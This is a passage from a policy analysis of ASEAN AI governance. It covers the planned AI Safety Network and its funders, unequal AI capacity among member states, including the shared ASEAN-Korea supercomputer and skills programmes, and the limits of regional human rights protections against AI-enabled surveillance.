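AI Safety Asia could still have suggested the idea earlier, in a meeting or an article. Its roundtable on Malaysia and Thailand took place in January 2025, the month of the ministers' decision. That was very late to inspire the project, because officials normally prepare such proposals well before ministers meet. The study also reprints part of a 2025 opinion article by Chua and two colleagues, which urged Malaysia to lead with an "ASEAN AI Safety Network". The article followed the ministers' endorsement unless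 it came out in the first two weeks of the year. The organisation could have raised the idea privately in 2024, but no published evidence supports this.

The network's preparation is much better documented. In February 2025 MyDIGITAL looked for a consultancy to carry out the feasibility study. In its *Request for Information (RFI)*, it asked for advice on the network's structure, governance, cost, funding and operations. The consultants would analyse the existing situation, the relevant laws and the technical resources the network needed. They would also hold four workshops, on safety frameworks, institutional design, training and international partnerships. Candidates had until 28 February to submit a work plan.

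Access Partnership evidently got the work, since it credits Gonzalez with leading the study. One requirement was experience with the ASEAN Secretariat, which he had from the roadmap. So the Malaysian centre led the process for the ministry, and a private consultant did much of the analysis. The request also shows that Malaysian officials meant to get an estimate of the network's cost, although they do not appear to have published one.

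The Brookings study might have influenced the wording of the declaration, which ASEAN's members were still drafting in the summer of 2025. General support for training and international partnerships in the declaration would not show this, because MyDIGITAL had put both subjects on the consultants' agenda in February. The study's more distinctive proposals, a special taskforce and a common position on catastrophic risk, would be better evidence, but published summaries of the declaration mention neither. The study probably did more to explain ASEAN's work to foreign readers than to change it.

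### Who pays, and what independence means

The independence that matters most here is a research organisation's ability to publish a conclusion its funder dislikes and still pay its staff. Few of the region's organisations have had that ability tested in public, but their funding sources suggest which conclusions each would find hardest to publish.

The Malaysian centre would struggle to publish a report arguing that the safety network should have its office in Singapore, because its host is a government agency and Malaysia's government had made the network one of its main projects. This helps explain why the sharpest Malaysian criticism of the plan came from a different think tank, ISIS Malaysia. Khazanah Research Institute is further from the ministry but is sponsored by a state fund. ERIA has many member governments, so each has less influence, though Japan has its own interests in how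 ASEAN governs AI.

Research centres inside government can still do useful work. They can get figures and meetings that outsiders cannot, and their advice is more likely to be carried out. The Malaysian centre can reasonably reply that its job is to put policy into practice. But its articles supporting the network should then be treated as the government's case for it, and readers who want a second opinion will need another source.

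Another difficulty is that Gonzalez works with technology companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, according to his profile. Microsoft also commissioned a white paper on how ASEAN governments should buy AI, according to Access Partnership's *Advancing Responsible AI Public Sector Procurement and Adoption in ASEAN*. The consultancy has therefore advised on the design of a network that might help a health ministry test products made by the consultancy's own clients. There is no evidence that this affected the advice, and a consultant who knows the companies may design something they will cooperate with. Still, the consultancy has little commercial reason to recommend that the network publish embarrassing test results.

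AI Safety Asia relies at least partly on philanthropy from outside the region. Luminate, a foundation set up by eBay's founder, committed $110,000 to it for 12 months in 2025, through the DotAsia Foundation. Luminate's *DotAsia Foundation* lists the grant under "information ecosystems". JueYan Zhang and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund offered the $100,000 for the New Delhi events. Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded the fund in 2023. It pools money from several donors and had made more than 150 grants by November 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

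Funders like these can choose which questions get studied, so they rarely need to dictate a conclusion. AI Safety Asia filed its New Delhi proposal under "global catastrophic risks", among other headings, while most respondents at its roundtables preferred a focus on societal harms. Its scenarios partly reconcile the two, since a deepfake or a power cut can worry people focused on either. But a small organisation that needs a new grant every year will notice which subjects attract funders, and its programme can change without any pressure from them.

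In its proposal, AI Safety Asia calls itself a "neutral convener". The Brookings Institution addresses doubts about neutrality with a standard notice in the study, which states that the conclusions are solely the authors' and do not reflect the views of the institution or its management. The notice makes clear who is responsible for the conclusions, but not who chose the subject. It is also easier to stay neutral between governments than about which risks deserve attention, and AI Safety Asia's name already implies a position on those risks.

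The Astralis Foundation, which funds the Singapore AI Safety Hub, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. Manifund reports that the foundation also pools contributions from more than a dozen donors and says none of them dominates. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the donors may still share the same opinion about which dangers matter. An organisation in Manila or Jakarta that adopted the rules would also have to turn down its own government's money and depend on foreign funding.

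Disclosure is a more realistic standard for most of these organisations. Anyone can look up the size of Luminate's grant and read what AI Safety Asia promised to do in New Delhi. If MyDIGITAL published the feasibility study, outsiders could judge whether the consultants' advice on the network's powers and funding suited ASEAN's members or the companies whose products the network may have to test.

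## How do regional bodies address unequal capacity among the member states?

In ASEAN's AI texts, equity means fair access to the technology. Officials apply this to countries, large and small firms, and groups within a country, such as women and people in remote areas. Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, warned in June 2026 that unequal access to AI would widen gaps within and between countries, according to Astro Awani's *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama* (2026). At their Cebu summit in May 2026, ASEAN leaders called narrowing development gaps "essential" to integration. ASEAN's work plan for narrowing these gaps includes training for Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Vietnam and Timor-Leste.

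Fairness, one of the seven principles in the 2024 guide, is about how an AI system treats people. The loan-scoring model from the earlier example is unfair if it wrongly refuses market traders in Jakarta more often than salaried workers. A small bank in Laos that cannot afford the model, or has nobody who can run it, faces a problem of equity instead. Progress on equity can make unfairness worse, because a cheap, biased model that every bank in the region could use would wrongly refuse market traders across the region.

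### How wide the gap is

The usual measure is the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a London consultancy. The 2025 edition scores 195 countries on 69 indicators covering policy, governance, infrastructure, public sector adoption, wider use of AI and resilience, according to The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* (2026). The Global Index on Responsible AI scores 135 countries and jurisdictions on how well they govern AI. The table combines the readiness ranks in Cruz's *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (2025) with the governance scores in The Nation's *Thailand beats global AI average but governance gaps remain*.

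| Country | Readiness rank, 2025 (of 195) | Responsible AI score, 2026 (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 7 | 45.21 |
| Thailand | 32 | 36.99 |
| Malaysia | 37 | 38.54 |
| Indonesia | 42 | 38.83 |
| Philippines | 49 | 32.98 |
| Vietnam | 57 | 41.56 |
| Brunei | 94 | – |
| Cambodia | 118 | 24.09 |
| Laos | 130 | 14.45 |
| Myanmar | 173 | 11.71 |
| Timor-Leste | 180 | – |

*Beyond the Matrix*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, still uses older ranks, which put Singapore 2nd, Laos 137th and Myanmar 143rd. Cambodia rose from 145th to 118th in a year, according to *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (2026) from AKP, the state news agency. Some of this movement probably reflects real change, but Oxford Insights also broadened the question behind the index for the 2025 edition, so a country could change rank without changing its policies.

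The two columns don't quite match. Vietnam ranks sixth in the region for readiness but second for governing AI, based on evidence up to September 2025, before it passed its AI law. Singapore is among the world's leaders in readiness, yet its score for responsible AI is about ten points below the average for richer countries. ASEAN's development work plan groups Vietnam with Laos and Myanmar, but that grouping no longer makes much sense for AI. Brunei, which is rich and outside the group, ranks well below Vietnam.

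Data on skilled staff and regulators are much poorer. In Singapore, around 9,000 public researchers can use the newest national supercomputer, as Koh reported in *Singapore launches new AI supercomputer to boost climate, healthcare research* (2026). There seems to be no comparable count of the people in each member state who can test an AI system, or of the officials who regulate AI. These may be the most important numbers for AI safety. CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* lists governance capacity, data and skills as the main differences between well-prepared governments and the rest.

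Most ASEAN members other than Singapore and Thailand lack their own high-performance computing systems, especially ones built on AI chips, according to Koo's *KISTI, 인도네시아에 ‘고성능 컴퓨팅’ 인프라 구축*, a Korean news report. ASEAN's most concrete remedy for unequal capacity addresses this shortage.

### The shared supercomputer

ASEAN's first shared supercomputer, the ASEAN-Korea HPC Facility, opened on 18 June 2026. It is in Cibinong, near Jakarta, and researchers elsewhere can use it remotely. According to ASEAN's history of the project, Singapore and Thailand proposed shared computing facilities in 2018. Opening one took eight years and required an outside donor. ASEAN (2026) announced at the opening that South Korea and Indonesia had together invested $16 million. The Korean-funded project has a budget of $10 million for 2024 to 2028, which suggests that Indonesia contributed about $6 million.

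The machine has 64 Nvidia H200 graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI models run on. Its theoretical peak is about 4.2 petaflops, or 4.2 quadrillion calculations per second. In tests it reached 3.1 petaflops, which ranked it 435th in the world in June 2026 and 462nd in November, according to TOP500's *ASEAN-Korea HPC Facility in Indonesia* (2026).

The ASEAN facility is small by current standards. Ten days before it opened, Singapore launched Aspire 2B, a supercomputer with more than 1,500 GPUs of the same type and 115 petaflops, about 27 times the capacity of the machine that eleven countries share (Malay Mail's *Singapore rolls out Aspire 2B supercomputer* (2026)). KISTI, the Korean institute that helped build the ASEAN facility, launched a $276 million, 614.7-petaflop machine for Korean researchers in November (The Korea Times' *Korea unveils $276 mil. 'Hangang' supercomputer*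 (2026)). The gap with industry is larger still. The Philippine finance secretary, Frederick Go, told a business summit that four American companies will spend more than $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026 (Daily Tribune's *Go pushes bigger Philippine role in global AI, chip race* (2026)), which is equivalent to spending the whole cost of the ASEAN facility about every 12 minutes.

A university in Phnom Penh without GPUs could use the facility in Cibinong to adapt an existing language model or improve a flood forecast. This would be a real gain, even though nobody will train a frontier model there.

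The *General Policy on Utilization of the ASEAN-Korea HPC Facility in Indonesia (AKF)*, from BRIN, the Indonesian research agency that hosts the facility, sets out who can use it. The lead researcher and at least half of each project team must be citizens of an ASEAN member state and work at an institution in one. Universities, government agencies and companies can apply, but the policy excludes military work and purely commercial production. Reviewers give 40% of the marks for scientific merit and 25% for a balanced spread of countries.

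Indonesia gets 35% of the capacity as host, and the other members share the rest equally. With ten other members, each has 6.5%, which is about four of the 64 GPUs. An ordinary project may use up to four, so one project of the maximum size would take up a country's whole quota while it ran. (The policy's list of member states leaves out Thailand. This looks like a drafting error, since the leaders described the facility as accessible to all members.)

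Equal shares are simple to agree on, but they do little to narrow the gap. Singapore is entitled to as much of the machine as Laos, although Singapore already has Aspire 2B and Laos has nothing like it. Laos benefits only if its researchers can write proposals good enough to pass review. The head of Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre made a similar point about his country's much larger machine in CNA's *Supercomputers alone won't speed up discoveries without trained researchers, says NSCC chief* (2026). The project also aims to train 160 specialists in four years, according to The Asia Business Daily. That is about 15 for each member state if they are spread evenly.

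The ASEAN-Korea HPC facility has no measured results yet. BRIN's *ASEAN-Korea HPC Facility in Indonesia* (2026) records that BRIN and KISTI were still explaining the rules to prospective users on 7 September 2026. The facility's scientific committee must compile an annual report on how much each member state used, which should show whether the poorer members' shares are going unused.

Like many aid donors, South Korea also benefits from the project. The facility includes 28 chips from the Korean company FuriosaAI, designed for running trained models, and Koo reports that the project is expected to help Korean AI chips and security software sell abroad.

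### Small firms

Micro, small and medium enterprises make up at least 97% of businesses in ASEAN and provide about 85% of jobs, but produce less than 45% of GDP, according to SunStar's *Digitalization, AI key to stronger Asean MSMEs* (2026). Officials hope that AI will make these enterprises more productive, but large companies could adopt it first and pull further ahead. The Philippines made helping smaller businesses use AI the main AI project of its year as chair, and on 15 November 2026 ASEAN leaders adopted a Declaration on AI-Powered MSME Growth.

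The leaders list the obstacles as low awareness, poor data, weak digital skills, the price of the technology and uneven infrastructure. Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth* reports that they want technology companies, universities and start-up incubators to work with governments to offer affordable AI tools, cloud services and training. Governments may assess how ready their small firms are for AI, using "voluntary and flexible" methods. An awareness campaign will take account of local languages. Access should be inclusive, particularly for women-led firms and businesses in rural and remote areas.

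The clause on women and rural firms is the declaration's clearest statement on equity within countries, but the published accounts mention no subsidy, no deadline and no target for how many such firms should benefit. A woman who runs a rice mill in a remote part of Laos would gain little from a discount on an AI bookkeeping service without a reliable connection, and even less if the service handled Lao badly. The leaders recognise each of these problems but leave each government to decide which ones to pay to solve.

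The digital ministers, their senior officials and the Working Group on AI Governance are to coordinate follow-up and share information. The Philippines will report on progress under an action plan. Those reports could usefully include the number of women-led and rural firms still using an AI tool a year after their training. The working group may find it awkward to help spread AI while also drafting guidance on governing it.

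The Philippines had also proposed an AI hub for small firms, which the leaders welcomed in May. It would offer tools, training and advice, and would help with what the leaders called the "sovereign compute gap" through industrial-scale shared computing. They did not define the term, but it presumably means the shortage of computing power under the region's own control. No budget, site or funder has been announced, and Asianet Newsable's account of the November declaration does not mention the hub.

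The closest project so far to the regional hub for industrial computing is a national one. In August the Philippine trade department and the internet company Converge launched plans for a centre for Filipino entrepreneurs, with training rooms, shared desks and fast internet in about 380 square metres (Daily Tribune, *Converge, DTI launch AI push for MSMEs*, 2026). The centre might help small businesses in Makati a good deal, but it doesn't offer industrial computing, and nobody has presented it as the regional hub.

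### AI Ready ASEAN

The largest programme by number of people reached is AI Ready ASEAN, which the ASEAN Foundation runs with support from Google. It teaches basic AI skills through an online platform in several national languages and through "master trainers", who teach others. By February 2026 it had reached 5.7 million people and had more than 3,000 master trainers, exceeding its original goal of 2,000, according to Daily Tribune's *ASEAN Foundation launches Digital Outlook, flags AI readiness gaps* (2026).

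The programme has reached 5.7 million people, a large number but still under 1% of the region's population. The figure measures contact, so it may include both people who finished a course and people who sat through a short talk. The foundation did not report how much either group learned. Governments or partner agencies in ten of the eleven member states have endorsed the programme. The exception is evidently Timor-Leste, the newest member, which has the lowest readiness rank.

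The foundation's research on schools found that 87% of students use AI to look for information and 75% use it to help with writing. They use it because it is useful, often without understanding how it works. Teachers, especially older ones, know less about AI than their students, and parents know the least. Many existing courses were impractical or did not fit what teachers do in class. In this case, access to AI has grown faster than the skill to use it. Giving students more AI tools would not close that gap, but training teachers and parents might.

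Google sells AI, and its support gives it some influence over what millions of people first learn about the technology. A course could teach people to write good prompts but little about when not to use a chatbot. There is no evidence that this course does so, and an independent test of what learners can do afterwards would settle the question better than speculation about motives.

### The dispute over AI sovereignty

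All these programmes rely on foreign technology or money, and governments disagree about how much that matters. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, argued in Jakarta on 17 June 2026 that most countries could not realistically own every layer of AI, from chips and models to data and applications. She said they should aim to govern AI effectively, choose their own technology partners and build a strong domestic industry (Baharudin, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, 2026). Teo also promised more Singaporean investment in shared resources, including governance toolkits and language models (Singapore's SEA-LION is the best-known example).

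Other leaders put more weight on control. Meutya, who spoke at the same conference, wanted countries to keep control of their data and have models suited to local languages and values. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, proposed in November that ASEAN develop its own AI strategy so that it would not have to choose between the superpowers (Thai PBS World's *PM presents Thailand’s vision for ASEAN*). Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto, told South Korea that month that ASEAN could be "more than just a market" for its semiconductor industry and offered to develop mineral processing together (The Jakarta Post's *Prabowo pushes for stronger ASEAN-South Korea semiconductor ties*, 2026). Malaysia's Anwar Ibrahim gave his warning about global technology corporations at the same round of summits.

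None of them proposed that each country build everything itself. They disagree only about which layers a country needs to control so that a supplier or a foreign government cannot dictate terms to it. Teo is clearly right about the most expensive layers. When four companies spend $700 billion in a year, neither Laos nor Indonesia can catch up through greater effort alone. Even the shared supercomputer, which BRIN's policy describes as a way to foster "regional digital sovereignty", is a Lenovo system with American GPUs and Korean accelerators.

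But the argument is easier to make from Singapore. Nine days before the Jakarta speech, Teo had welcomed Aspire 2B because work that Singapore once sent overseas could now be done at home. A country with its own supercomputer, language model and testing experts can choose its partners from a fairly strong position. Timor-Leste is also free to choose, but it may have to accept whichever company offers the cheapest package, and then find that its records and trained staff are tied to that company's system.

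The fear of lasting dependence is therefore reasonable, but owning more hardware is often a bad way to address it. A poor country would probably be better protected by contracts that let it move its data elsewhere, a second supplier for essential services, and a few people who can check the first supplier's claims. These cost much less than a data centre. They are also part of governing AI well, so Teo's position is sound only if the poorer members acquire them.

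### Using AI and governing it

So far, regional programmes mainly build capacity to use AI. The declaration is about adoption by small firms, AI Ready ASEAN teaches the public, and the supercomputer is for research. Joint AI projects under the trade treaty will probably be similar.

In the declaration, the leaders want entrepreneurs to learn to assess AI's risks and to stay accountable for decisions they make with its help. They also encourage governments to strengthen voluntary governance frameworks. The supercomputer's priority research areas include AI and "trusted digital infrastructure". Testing AI models is not a listed priority, but a regulator or university could plausibly apply to use the machine for it under either heading. Four H200s can run many downloadable models, though probably not the largest. Singapore also gives training and other support to Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam,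 according to the International Science Council (2026).

Wider use of AI could help governments regulate it. Officials who have used a chatbot at work are less likely to write poor rules for AI, and a country where hardly anyone uses AI has little to regulate. Teaching millions of people to recognise a chatbot's mistakes is also a safety measure in the broad sense. But wider use does not automatically produce regulators. Thailand does comparatively well on workforce and infrastructure in the responsible AI index, but scores only 29.57 out of 100 for AI policy. Vietnam's high score suggests that a government can work on its rules before its infrastructure is excellent.

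Testing AI systems requires different resources from adopting them, and most of these cost less. In the earlier example of a medical chatbot in Laos, the testers needed pharmacists more than a supercomputer. Laos lacked people to do the testing, and the regional programmes train few people for it. If a tenth of the 160 computing specialists learned to evaluate AI systems and then worked for regulators, every member state could have at least one.

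Regulators also need some authority and information at home. The responsible AI index recommends that Thailand publish a register of the AI systems its agencies use and set standards for buying them. Both would require staff time and political will more than equipment. The Philippines recently adopted a national AI governance framework through Executive Order 131, with a council to coordinate it across government, according to Daily Tribune's *DICT pushes wider AI adoption among MSMEs* (2026). ASEAN could help its smaller members do the same by lending them a few experienced officials for a year, which would cost far less than $16 million.

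## How far do regional AI policies protect human rights?

ASEAN's AI texts include principles of fairness and privacy, and the declaration on ASEAN AI Safe presents safety as a way to protect citizens' rights. But none of these texts lets a person complain about an AI system or requires a government to restrict its own use of one. ASEAN's human rights commission, AICHR, cannot investigate a member state either. If a police camera wrongly identifies someone as a suspect, that person therefore depends on national law, which in some member states makes exceptions for public bodies.

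### The 2012 declaration

ASEAN leaders adopted the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration on 18 November 2012. Like the AI guides, it is soft law. It covers most of the rights that AI systems put at risk. Article 21 protects privacy, including personal data, and Article 23 protects freedom of opinion and expression. Article 5 gives people the right to an effective remedy from a court or another authority, but only for violations of rights they already have under national law.

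Critics object mainly to three general clauses in the declaration. Article 6 balances rights with duties, Article 7 allows for different national contexts in how rights are realised, and Article 8 permits limits on every right in the declaration for purposes that include national security, public order and public morality. In AmerBON's *Interpretation of Articles 6, 7 & 8*, a representative to AICHR lists these clauses and replies to the critics.

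A government that used facial recognition to identify people at a protest could cite all three. The protesters could reply that Article 8 permits only limits that are based in law and meet the "just requirements" of a democratic society. Their argument is reasonable, since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 has a similar clause with a shorter list of purposes. But no regional court or commission has the power to decide who is right, so in practice each government interprets the limits on its own conduct.

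More than 50 organisations rejected the declaration in a joint statement, Human Rights Watch's *Civil Society Denounces Adoption of Flawed ASEAN Human Rights Declaration* (2012). They objected that many articles make rights subject to national laws instead of requiring those laws to respect the rights, and that the declaration omits freedom of association and freedom from enforced disappearance. The omission of freedom of association matters for AI because software that maps people's contacts can expose the members of a banned political group. The International Commission of Jurists (ICJ) added that AICHR had drafted the text with almost no consultation of civil society and had never made the drafts public.

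The leaders tried to answer such concerns with a companion text, the Phnom Penh Statement. In it, ASEAN reaffirms its commitment to the Universal Declaration and to other human rights instruments "to which ASEAN Member States are parties". That phrase leaves large gaps because Brunei, Malaysia, Myanmar and Singapore have not joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on privacy, expression and assembly. At their Cebu summit in May 2026, the leaders similarly referred to rights instruments "as subscribed to by" the members.

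### What AICHR may do

AICHR has been ASEAN's "overarching" human rights institution since 2009. Its terms of reference describe it as a consultative body and give it 14 functions, including studies, training, public education and advice to other ASEAN bodies on request (ASEAN, 2009). It may obtain information from member states, but it has no power to demand documents, inspect a police database or rule on a complaint. It decides by consensus, so a government can block criticism of itself.

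Each government appoints one representative to AICHR, who is accountable to that government. The terms also require representatives to act impartially, which is hard when their governments can replace them at any time. AICHR may use money from outside ASEAN only for promoting human rights, training and education, so a foreign donor could not fund an investigation. The regional human rights bodies of Africa, the Americas and Europe have complaints systems and political independence, according to Northeastern Law's *Civil Society Advocates a More Robust Regional Mechanism* (2014).

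In November 2025, AICHR adopted guidelines for handling the correspondence it receives (AICHR, 2025). If police in a member state arrested a woman because facial recognition software had wrongly matched her to a suspect, she could complain by email or through AICHR's website. The ASEAN Secretariat would acknowledge her complaint and forward it to the "representative concerned", presumably the one her government appointed, with a copy to the chair.

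That representative may ask the police or a national human rights institution for information, or recommend that AICHR take the matter up. The representative may also do nothing, because follow-up is voluntary and the guidelines set no deadline. The Secretariat keeps a record of all complaints, which the public cannot see, and updates AICHR at each meeting. The woman therefore could not find out from AICHR whether anyone else had complained about the same software.

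AICHR's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) records 60 such communications received between July 2025 and June 2026 but does not give their subjects or outcomes. That is very few for such a large region, but the procedure gives people little reason to write.

Participants in ASEAN's human rights dialogue in November 2025 proposed a formal mechanism to receive and investigate complaints. Such a change would probably take years. AICHR's terms of reference were due for a first review after five years, in 2014, and under its new work plan the commission still plans annual consultations on reviewing them until 2030. Even routine work can be slow. AICHR took almost 11 months to adopt the summary of a two-day consultation on stronger human rights mechanisms (AICHR, 2026).

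### Rights in the AI texts

The 2024 guide on AI governance turns some rights into principles for companies. They should take care that automated decisions do not worsen discrimination, and protect personal data as the law requires. This advice is useful to the loan-scoring company in the earlier example, but an applicant refused by the bank cannot use the guide to demand an explanation or a second decision. The guide also mainly covers commercial uses of AI, so it offers little to people harmed by the police or a welfare ministry.

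Roupakia and colleagues reviewed the regional and national texts as they stood in March 2025 and found few enforceable safeguards. The regional frameworks, including the Responsible AI Roadmap, commit ASEAN to inclusion, but efforts at inclusion mostly concerned the data in AI systems, with little attention to whether the public had a say. Policies in the region were also undeveloped on how to override or shut down a harmful system, and on legal limits to mass surveillance and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour, usually to decide how an authority treats them).

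The declaration on ASEAN AI Safe came seven months later and did not fill these gaps. According to CADE, it describes AI safety as essential for protecting citizens' rights, building public trust and keeping ASEAN competitive. It does not attach any specific duty to those rights.

One reason for this thin treatment is that different officials deal with AI and with human rights. The digital ministers belong to ASEAN's economic community, while AICHR reports to the foreign ministers. The leaders' statement from Cebu also separates the subjects, describing AI as a "transformative tool" for small businesses and health services and mentioning human rights instruments in a different paragraph, on political and security plans. The closest it comes to joining them is the leaders' promise of plans against violence towards women and children, including "in the digital domain". EU and ASEAN foreign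 ministers also treated the subjects separately when they met in April 2026. In Council of the EU's *25th ASEAN-EU Ministerial Meeting* (2026), the ministers welcome their human rights dialogue 22 paragraphs before they welcome cooperation on AI governance.

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights expects more of states. A June 2026 report sets out their obligations throughout the life of an AI system and makes human rights due diligence the central concept, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. Due diligence generally means finding out whom a system could harm, acting on the findings and continuing to check while the system is in use. A police force, for example, would start this work before buying cameras. ASEAN's guide recommends something similar for companies, while the UN report covers governments' obligations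 to the people they govern.

### Civil society's place in ASEAN AI Safe

In a favourable reading of the declaration, CADE concludes that civil society organisations are "intended contributors" and not peripheral observers. The leaders say AI safety needs coordination among governments, industry, academia, civil society and communities. They also list civil society among the network's partners and encourage wide participation in discussions.

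The declaration describes digital rights groups as partners, but this does not guarantee them a seat on the planned governing council, which would consist of senior officials. The published accounts do not describe how a group would apply to take part, whether it could see drafts, or whether the network would have to answer its objections. The declaration would allow a digital rights group in Jakarta to have a regular place on an expert panel, or only an invitation to a public event once a year.

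So far the declaration has brought civil society no visible access, partly because the network was not operating by early December 2026. The preparations are not encouraging either. Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem* describes Malaysia consulting member states before the declaration. American companies met members of ASEAN's AI working group at the business council's workshop. The public accounts mention no comparable event for rights groups, though these groups may have had private meetings.

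AICHR's arrangement is a possible, if modest, model. It gives organisations consultative status, which lets them be heard but not vote, and meets them as a group. AI came up at the meeting in July 2025. In the following year, AICHR accepted three of ten applicants, the first new ones since 2018, bringing the total to 33. For ASEAN AI Safe, even a similar arrangement would improve on a general promise of partnership, particularly if the network had to publish its replies to what the groups told it.

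### Surveillance and content control

Several governments in the region have used digital surveillance in ways that the AI guides do not address. In December 2020 Myanmar's civilian government switched on more than 300 cameras in the capital, Naypyidaw, as part of an anti-crime project. The system used technology from the Chinese company Huawei to scan faces and number plates and alert the authorities to people on a wanted list. The army seized power seven weeks later and took over the cameras. A promise of responsible use from the officials who bought the system would have done little to restrain the army.

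In Thailand's southern border provinces, where most people belong to the Malay Muslim minority, the security authorities required mobile phone users in 2019 and 2020 to register their SIM cards with a facial scan. Those who didn't could lose their service. The authorities had a serious reason, since insurgents in the area had set off bombs with mobile phones, but the rule put the whole population under suspicion. Article 8 of the 2012 ASEAN Human Rights Declaration would let the government cite national security, and no regional body could test whether a narrower measure would have worked.

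Mistakes are a further danger, even when the purpose is legitimate. Roupakia and colleagues cite 2018 research that found facial recognition misidentified women and people with darker skin more often than others. Newer systems are more accurate, so those error rates are a poor guide to the systems police use now. Police still need to test any system they buy on the population they will monitor, but ASEAN has no rule requiring this.

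Digital rights groups have gathered some of the best evidence of surveillance in the region. In July 2022 the Thai group iLaw, the regional group DigitalReach and Citizen Lab, a research centre in Toronto, reported that Pegasus spyware had infected the phones of at least 30 Thai activists, academics and other critics of the government. Pegasus is a hacking tool, not an AI system, but the case shows how hard surveillance can be to prove. The researchers needed the victims' phones to find traces of the spyware, and a person scanned by a camera in the street usually has no such evidence.

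Under a Vietnamese decree in force since December 2024, social media platforms have 24 hours from a request to remove content that the authorities consider illegal. Large platforms rely heavily on automated moderation, and the short deadline gives them a reason to remove too much. Users whose posts are removed may not learn whether an official, an employee or a program made the decision.

Rights advocates want firmer rules for such uses. The Philippines' Commission on Human Rights asked legislators to build human rights principles into several AI bills, according to Newsbytes.PH's *CHR urges human rights safeguards in proposed AI laws* (2026). It warned about discrimination, privacy and the effects of automation on workers. Roupakia and colleagues go further and recommend a legal ban on mass biometric surveillance and social scoring, and independent oversight bodies with enforcement powers.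 They also want a person involved in important decisions that public agencies make with AI. These proposals would have applied to the cameras in Naypyidaw, but a legal ban is unlikely to restrain an army that has just overthrown the government.

### AICHR's work on AI

AICHR has put AI on its agenda but has done little about it yet. Participants raised the subject in April 2025 at a consultation on AICHR's next programme. The resulting *Five-Year Work Plan 2026-2030* (2025) schedules a regional consultation every year on the "negative impacts" of AI and other advanced technologies on human rights. These consultations are intended to produce a "common approach and position".

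The plan is more direct about risks than most of ASEAN's AI texts, which tend to mention them only after the benefits. It also includes yearly consultations on a safe and equitable digital environment, and work on how the declaration's article on free expression applies online. But for the consultations on AI, the plan names only ASEAN's information and culture officials as partners. The senior digital officials, who oversee the AI working group, are listed instead for the items on online expression and the digital environment. They could still join the AI consultations as "other relevant" bodies. If they do not, the next AI guide could be written without considering any position AICHR agrees on.

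By the end of June 2026, AICHR had not held an event devoted to AI. Its annual report describes more than two dozen activities, on subjects from drug policy to human rights at sea. The report mentions AI as an emerging issue and as a topic in talks with foreign ministers, civil society groups, Japan and New Zealand. The first of the planned consultations could still have taken place in the second half of 2026.

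The AICHR events closest to this topic were about online harm. In November 2025 AICHR held a consultation in Brunei on children's mental health in the digital age. In April 2026 it met in Singapore to discuss online harms to women and children. Participants also visited a TikTok centre and heard how the company's moderation and recommendation systems work. All eleven ASEAN members have joined the UN conventions on the rights of women and of children, which probably makes these subjects easier to agree on than police surveillance. Governments can also present themselves as protectors on these subjects.

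AICHR's public statements follow a similar pattern. Its chair in 2025, Edmund Bon Tai Soon, gave an earthquake and the COVID-19 pandemic as examples of events on which it had issued press releases, according to ASEAN's *AICHR consultation charts path, strategies and recommendations*. It issued another on online scams in September 2025. None of these required AICHR to criticise a member government's use of technology.

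### When governments write the rules

The main objection to ASEAN's approach is that governments write the rules even though some of them are a source of the harm. A ministry that wants to monitor protesters has no reason to support a regional ban on doing so, and it can block one under the consensus rule. The principle of non-interference also discourages other members from criticising it. ICJ's *Memorandum on TOR of AICHR* (2014) identifies that principle as one of the provisions that may prevent AICHR from fully protecting human rights. The objection explains rather well why the AI texts contain a good deal about what companies should do and very little about police or security agencies.

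Defenders of the approach reply that norms develop gradually. In 2012 Indonesia's foreign minister, Marty Natalegawa, called the new declaration a benchmark by which ASEAN could "be kept honest", as VOA Khmer reported. Navi Pillay, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, thought parts of the declaration fell below international standards, but told UN News that other regional systems had improved over time and that ASEAN's would too.

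There has been some progress since then. Leaders adopted two more human rights declarations in October 2025, on the environment and on development and peace. In July 2026 AICHR discussed a possible ASEAN Human Rights Index, according to ASEAN (2026). The most practical example is the 2025 guideline against punishing trafficking victims for crimes they were forced to commit. AICHR produced it with the officials responsible for transnational crime, and they are now preparing training materials for prosecutors and judges, as well as indicators for identifying victims. If the training reaches the courts, the guideline could keep some victims out of prison even though it isn't legally binding.

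This is evidence for gradual norm-building, but it applies only partly to AI. Governments can protect trafficking victims while blaming criminals for most of the harm, whereas a guideline on facial recognition would restrict their own police. AICHR also still has no power to investigate complaints 17 years after it began work, so the region has made much faster progress in writing norms than in enforcing them.

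People can also protect their rights through national courts and data protection laws, which don't depend on ASEAN. In 2014, for example, the Philippine Supreme Court struck down a provision that had let the justice department block online material without a court order. Most ASEAN countries now have data protection laws. Indonesia's gives people a right to object to some automated decisions, which is more useful to someone refused a loan than anything in the regional guides.

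However, these protections are weakest against the state. Roupakia and colleagues found that few of the region's laws explicitly require a privacy impact assessment for automated decisions, and that some leave public bodies outside the main system of oversight. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act, for instance, does not apply to public agencies, which have separate rules. Courts also need evidence, and in November 2024 a Thai court dismissed an activist's case against the maker of Pegasus because it was not satisfied that the spyware had infected his phone. National law therefore works well for many complaints against companies but is much less reliable for secret surveillance.

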